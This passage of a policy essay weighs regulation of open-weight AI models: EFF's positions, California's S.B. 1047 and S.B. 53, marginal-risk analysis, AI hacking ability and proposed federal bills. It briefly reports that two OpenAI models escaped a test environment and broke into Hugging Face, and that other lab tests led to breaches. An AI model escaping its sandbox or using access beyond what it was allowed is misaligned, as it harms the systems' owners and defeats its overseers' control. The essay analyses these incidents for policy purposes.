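Artists face a cost barrier too. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff noted that an artist can find out whether a developer used a particular work only by filing a lawsuit, which many cannot afford. Alajaji replied that uncertainty about training data had not stopped people from suing, and pointed to more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies. The committee's argument is stronger, because that count leaves out artists who never found out their work was used or couldn't pay a lawyer.

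Creators could also lose income. CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, projected in 2024 that AI could take up to 21% of film and television creators' revenue by 2028. The forecast comes from a group that represents copyright owners, and staff of the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee cautioned that few studies have measured AI's effect on jobs and incomes.

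Walsh told EFF's podcast that it was "really understandable" for artists to turn to copyright, because their finances are precarious and they "deserve to make a living". She expected AI to replace stock photography and other less creative work, but thought the higher end of the market was safe. She called copyright a "bandaid" and said the best tool artists have is "banding together to negotiate with collective power", though she admitted that it isn't good enough yet. One reason is that US antitrust law generally keeps freelancers, including many illustrators, from bargaining together over prices.

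The unions that already do this kind of bargaining backed A.B. 412, with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA co-sponsoring it and the Animation Guild and the Writers Guild of America West supporting it. A union can't bargain effectively over the use of its members' work without knowing who used that work. Walsh's preferred remedy therefore depends on some of the disclosure that EFF opposed, even if this bill was a clumsy way to get it.

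A size threshold could have reduced the conflict. A.B. 412 had none, although California legislators had written one into S.B. 1047 two years earlier. To help open developers, the threshold would have to be based on the developer's size rather than the model's, because volunteers often start from a model that a very large company trained. Even then, they would depend on that company's willingness to keep releasing weights once it was accountable for the material used to train them.

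## Whether the argument survives the safety case for stricter controls

Copyright law can work after the fact because money makes up for most of the loss. Some harms from AI could be too large or too permanent for that. People who want stricter control of powerful open models argue from three premises:

1. Some models can enable severe harm, such as a biological attack or a long failure of the power grid.
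2. A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, and users can remove the safeguards.
3. Punishing people who misuse a model may come too late.

If all three hold for a model, a government has good reason to step in before release. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They acknowledged that open models bring large benefits and did not oppose most releases. But they thought some of the more capable models that developers might soon build would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They wanted developers to assess the risks beforehand and consider alternatives, such as giving access to vetted researchers.

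In *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, David Evan Harris (2023), a former Meta employee, proposed pausing new open releases until developers met safety requirements, licensing models above certain thresholds, and holding developers liable for misuse they could reasonably foresee. He favored thresholds because "not all unsecured models pose a threat". But some of his suggested thresholds were very low. A model could count as higher risk because it cost more than $100,000 to train or had more than 10 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. A university laboratory could exceed either limit with a harmless model.

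Walsh's clearest statement of the opposing approach came in February 2026, when Noble, Trendacosta and Walsh (2026), in *Smart AI Policy Means Examining Its Real Harms and Benefits*, urged lawmakers to look at "a given use or tool, by a given entity, in a specific context". They mainly had in mind harms such as mass surveillance and wrongly denied benefits, and did not discuss open weights. Their wording still leaves room for a rule about one especially dangerous tool.

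### "Support if amended"

EFF had to respond to the safety case in 2024, when California considered S.B. 1047. Its letter was signed by Hayley Tsukayama, then EFF's associate director of legislative activism, rather than by Walsh. EFF (2024) took a "support if amended" position, asking the legislature to cut the bill down to CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give people an alternative to the large companies' machines. This amendment would have removed nearly all the safety rules.

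Tsukayama first objected to the bill's vague definitions. The bill used "unsafe behavior" without defining it, and its list of hazardous capabilities ended with other threats of "comparable severity". She asked who would decide what was comparable. The rest of the list was fairly specific, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It covered weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, and equally costly crimes by a model acting on its own. A developer could have planned around those categories but not the open-ended one.

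She also objected to "criminal penalties" for developers whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong, but this overstated the bill. The March 20 version, which the committee analyzed, required developers to certify their determinations under penalty of perjury, and an honest mistake is not perjury. However, California law treats an unqualified claim that the speaker doesn't know to be true as a false one, so an executive who certified a model without evidence would have risked a perjury charge.

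The main penalties were civil. The state could seek up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A developer who made a good-faith error could avoid them by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and taking the model out of operation. Tsukayama was right that 30 days is short, since developers might not discover a dangerous ability for months. A developer who had already released the weights could not have taken every copy out of operation.

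Walsh is right that developers cannot control what people do with a released model, and Harris would agree. EFF concluded that the state should not punish the developer for what users do, whereas Harris concluded that the developer should not release a dangerous model. EFF's conclusion is fairer to a developer who could not have foreseen the misuse, but Harris's is more persuasive if tests before release have shown what the model can do.

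Tsukayama also warned that a focus on catastrophic risks draws attention away from harms people already suffer. In 2024 that was a reasonable worry, because a legislature has limited time, but it is weaker now that AI systems have broken into real computer networks.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which is close to Walsh's view. He also objected that it covered only the largest models, and said smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. A bill rewritten to meet that objection might have covered many more open developers.

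A year later he signed S.B. 53. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Developers of such models must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. A volunteer who retrains a downloaded model does not become a frontier developer under the law. S.B. 53 also created a group to plan CalCompute, the part of S.B. 1047 that EFF liked.

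S.B. 53's revenue threshold resembles the proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) to regulate large developers instead of particular models or uses. The threshold fits Walsh's concern for small developers, but the law does not give the state power to stop a release. A large company can publish its plans, follow them, and still release weights that later turn out to be dangerous.

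### From phishing emails to break-ins

EFF's letter quoted an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to show why nobody can simply build a "safe" model. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask her to click a link. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to. A developer therefore couldn't prevent a model from writing phishing emails without preventing it from writing emails altogether.

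Agents make the example much less convincing. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running programs or sending messages. In June 2026 Guariglia told Congress on EFF's behalf that advances in models and agents had "dramatically reduced the skill required to find vulnerabilities", the flaws that let an attacker into a computer system. An agent that breaks into a network may find the flaw, write the code to exploit it, and run that code, so it does the harmful part itself, unlike the model that writes an email.

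Context still matters, because a hospital's own security team might run the same attack with permission. But this now supports controlling access, because a company that offers a model as a service can check who its customers are and watch for signs of an unauthorized attack. The developer of an open model can't do either once someone has downloaded it.

The most prominent break-in of 2026 involved no malicious user. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Other laboratories' tests also led to breaches, including one of the Australian healthcare system's website, according to McKinney and Python. A law against criminal use would not have prevented these accidents, but a rule on how companies test their agents might have.

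### What an open model adds

Marginal risk is the risk an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools make possible. Suppose criminals already hack into 20 hospitals a year, and the release of an open model raises that to 23. The marginal risk is three extra attacks a year, even if the criminals use the new model for all 23.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to measure how much risk open models add. An analyst identifies a threat, then asks how serious it is without open models and how well existing defenses work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse and asks how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. They applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not established how much risk open models added.

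The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same idea in July 2024. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. Defenders of open models can fairly cite the decision not to restrict them, but that decision was based on the evidence in 2024.

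Marginal risk also depends on the starting point. Suppose there are 20 hospital break-ins a year, and each of ten successive releases adds three more. Each release looks minor, but the annual total rises to 50. A regulator who compares each model only with the one before it would never find a reason to act.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, a lag that can support either side. If criminals can already get similar help from a closed model, an open one adds little. But companies can monitor how closed models are used and restrict who gets access, as Anthropic did when it at first gave its Mythos model only to a small group of partners. An open model that catches up with a restricted one may therefore be the first model that capable that criminals can use without being monitored.

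Writing for EFF, Noble and McSherry (2026) argued in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that "nothing about Mythos is so uniquely dangerous" that it needed its own export controls. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* also said that Mythos was not unique, and many of its signatories use other models, including open ones, for security work every day. This is a strong objection to singling out Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the models are safe. If several companies' models can break into networks, the government may have reason to worry about all of them.

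EFF's own security staff were worried by October. Quintin and McKinney (2026), in *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse*, advised the public on how to protect itself. According to *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026), EFF expects attackers to compromise computers more often because frontier models have made it cheap to find flaws unknown to the software's maker. Meserole (2026), testifying to Congress for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, described current models' hacking abilities as part of a long trend but also a credible risk to critical infrastructure.

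Moonshot's newest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much better at hacking than its predecessor, even though the Chinese company took more precautions than many developers do. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, 48 points below the filtered model.

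Defenders can use such models too. An article in Lawfare describes a company that used an open-weight model on its own machines to investigate an intrusion. The company finished in hours what would usually take days, without having to send sensitive data to anyone else. A ban would have taken that tool away from the company, while a foreign attacker could have kept using a copy.

The lag also gives defenders some time. If a closed model finds a flaw in January, an open model might not find it until at least May, and by then the software's maker may have fixed it. But the fix helps only people who install it, and Guariglia warned that the delay before installation, which he called the "patch gap", is too long on many government and critical systems, some of which nobody can update at all. He urged the government to keep its systems current, disclose flaws instead of saving them for surveillance,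 and fund programming languages that prevent common memory errors, which account for at least 65% of vulnerabilities.

These policies are good whether or not Congress restricts open models. They also make a temporary delay more attractive than a permanent ban, because a few months can be enough to repair software. None of this applies to biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software fix, which a company can send out overnight.

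### The fight over Chinese models

Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026, and released its weights on July 27. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, cites independent measures that put K3 within one generation of the best American models. US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The White House came to favor banning particular Chinese open models rather than all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

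More than 200 companies and organizations, including Mozilla and Hugging Face, eventually signed the industry letter of July 24. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) admits that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but answers that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. These points count against banning all open weights, but they don't show that every model is safe to release, since a defender could get a dangerous model through controlled access.

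OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would keep lower-risk open models available and require stronger evaluations for models capable of serious harm, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), accused the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and would gain from weaker competition. Many of the letter's signatories also have money at stake, because they sell access to open models or the chips that run them.

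Whether Amodei's proposal amounts to a ban depends on the test. A sensible evaluator would test an open model without its safeguards, since users can remove them. A model with dangerous abilities would then fail, even though a company might safely offer the same model as a monitored service. The test could work as a ban on the most capable open models, but a small model for translating medical forms should pass easily.

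TechRepublic reports that nearly 200 American startups opposed broad restrictions because losing cheap models would raise their costs and strengthen the largest vendors, much as Walsh would predict. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made this appeal in December. The Atlantic Council comes closest to Walsh's reasoning in its case against a ban on Chinese models, under the heading "Regulate conduct, not code".

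### What Congress has proposed

No major federal proposal to regulate frontier AI had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Several would affect open developers differently from companies that sell access online:

| Proposal | Main requirement | Problem for an open developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down the most advanced models | Cannot shut down copies on other people's machines |
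| MONITOR Act | Get government approval before releasing an advanced model | May never get approval, because the release is permanent |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Accept liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | May have to pay for what a distant copy does |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the kill-switch bill days after OpenAI disclosed its cyber incident (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). If "shut down" means shutting down every copy of a model, the bill would ban open releases of the most advanced models, even though it doesn't mention open releases. Congress could avoid this by limiting the shutdown duty to computers the developer controls, but the government would then have no way to stop a dangerous open model.

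Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a government license, so it raises the free-speech problem most directly. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, even though courts may decide that weights are not speech.

Requiring approval before release would also do nothing about the risks from models that companies use internally. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, whom Encode quotes, points out that many of the most worrying risks come from such models. Barriers to release would also make outside experts wait longer to examine the models. The OpenAI incident supports her point about internal use, because the models did their damage during a test.

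In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a division of labor close to the one in Walsh's work. Their draft would have barred states for three years from regulating model development but let them keep regulating how people use AI, according to ClearanceJobs (2026). It would have blocked another S.B. 1047 but left states free to ban predictive policing. The draft was narrower than the complete ban on state AI rules that Walsh and her co-authors had opposed in February.

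### Who answers for the harm

EFF responds to the break-ins by arguing that AI companies should be held to ordinary security standards. In September, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues urged legislators to focus on "immediate, demonstrated risks" and to close gaps in existing law that let companies risk the public's security. They argued that stronger sandboxing, which isolates a program from other systems, and better monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face breach. McKinney and Python add that the companies did not notice most of the incidents until long afterward.

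EFF's cybersecurity proposals address accidents inside laboratories well. They would have the company control something it can control, and would require little of a volunteer who retrains a small image model. But a laboratory's sandbox cannot contain a copy of a model that a criminal has downloaded and runs at home. EFF does not appear to have published a position on banning open weights, so the proposals leave the hardest part of the safety case mostly unanswered.

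On EFF's podcast in 2024, Walsh's colleague Jacob Hoffman-Andrews said that responsibility for a system's mistake should go "all the way up the chain" to the people who decided to use the system, and not stop at the employee who failed to catch the mistake. Walsh added that some organizations adopt an algorithm to avoid liability, because "you can't hold a machine accountable really". They agreed that an organization should not be able to use the system to avoid responsibility. Neither of them said when a developer should be responsible for what someone else does with a model.

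Their approach works well for an agency that uses a faulty program to deny people health care, because a court can identify the agency and order it to stop. Hoffman-Andrews said that a system shown to cause harm should be "pulled out of operation and either fixed or discontinued". But nobody can do that with weights that thousands of people have copied, and the person using them may be a criminal in a country that won't extradite him.

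For the few models that could help someone cause a disaster, the developer's decision to release the weights is the last one that anyone can reliably control. Making developers liable for every later misuse would scare off volunteers as well as reckless companies. Requiring the largest developers to test their most capable models before release would affect far fewer people, and EFF's 2024 letter called assessing such risks "good practice" that "should be standard". Neither Walsh nor EFF has clearly answered the harder question of whether a regulator should be able to block a release when the test goes badly.
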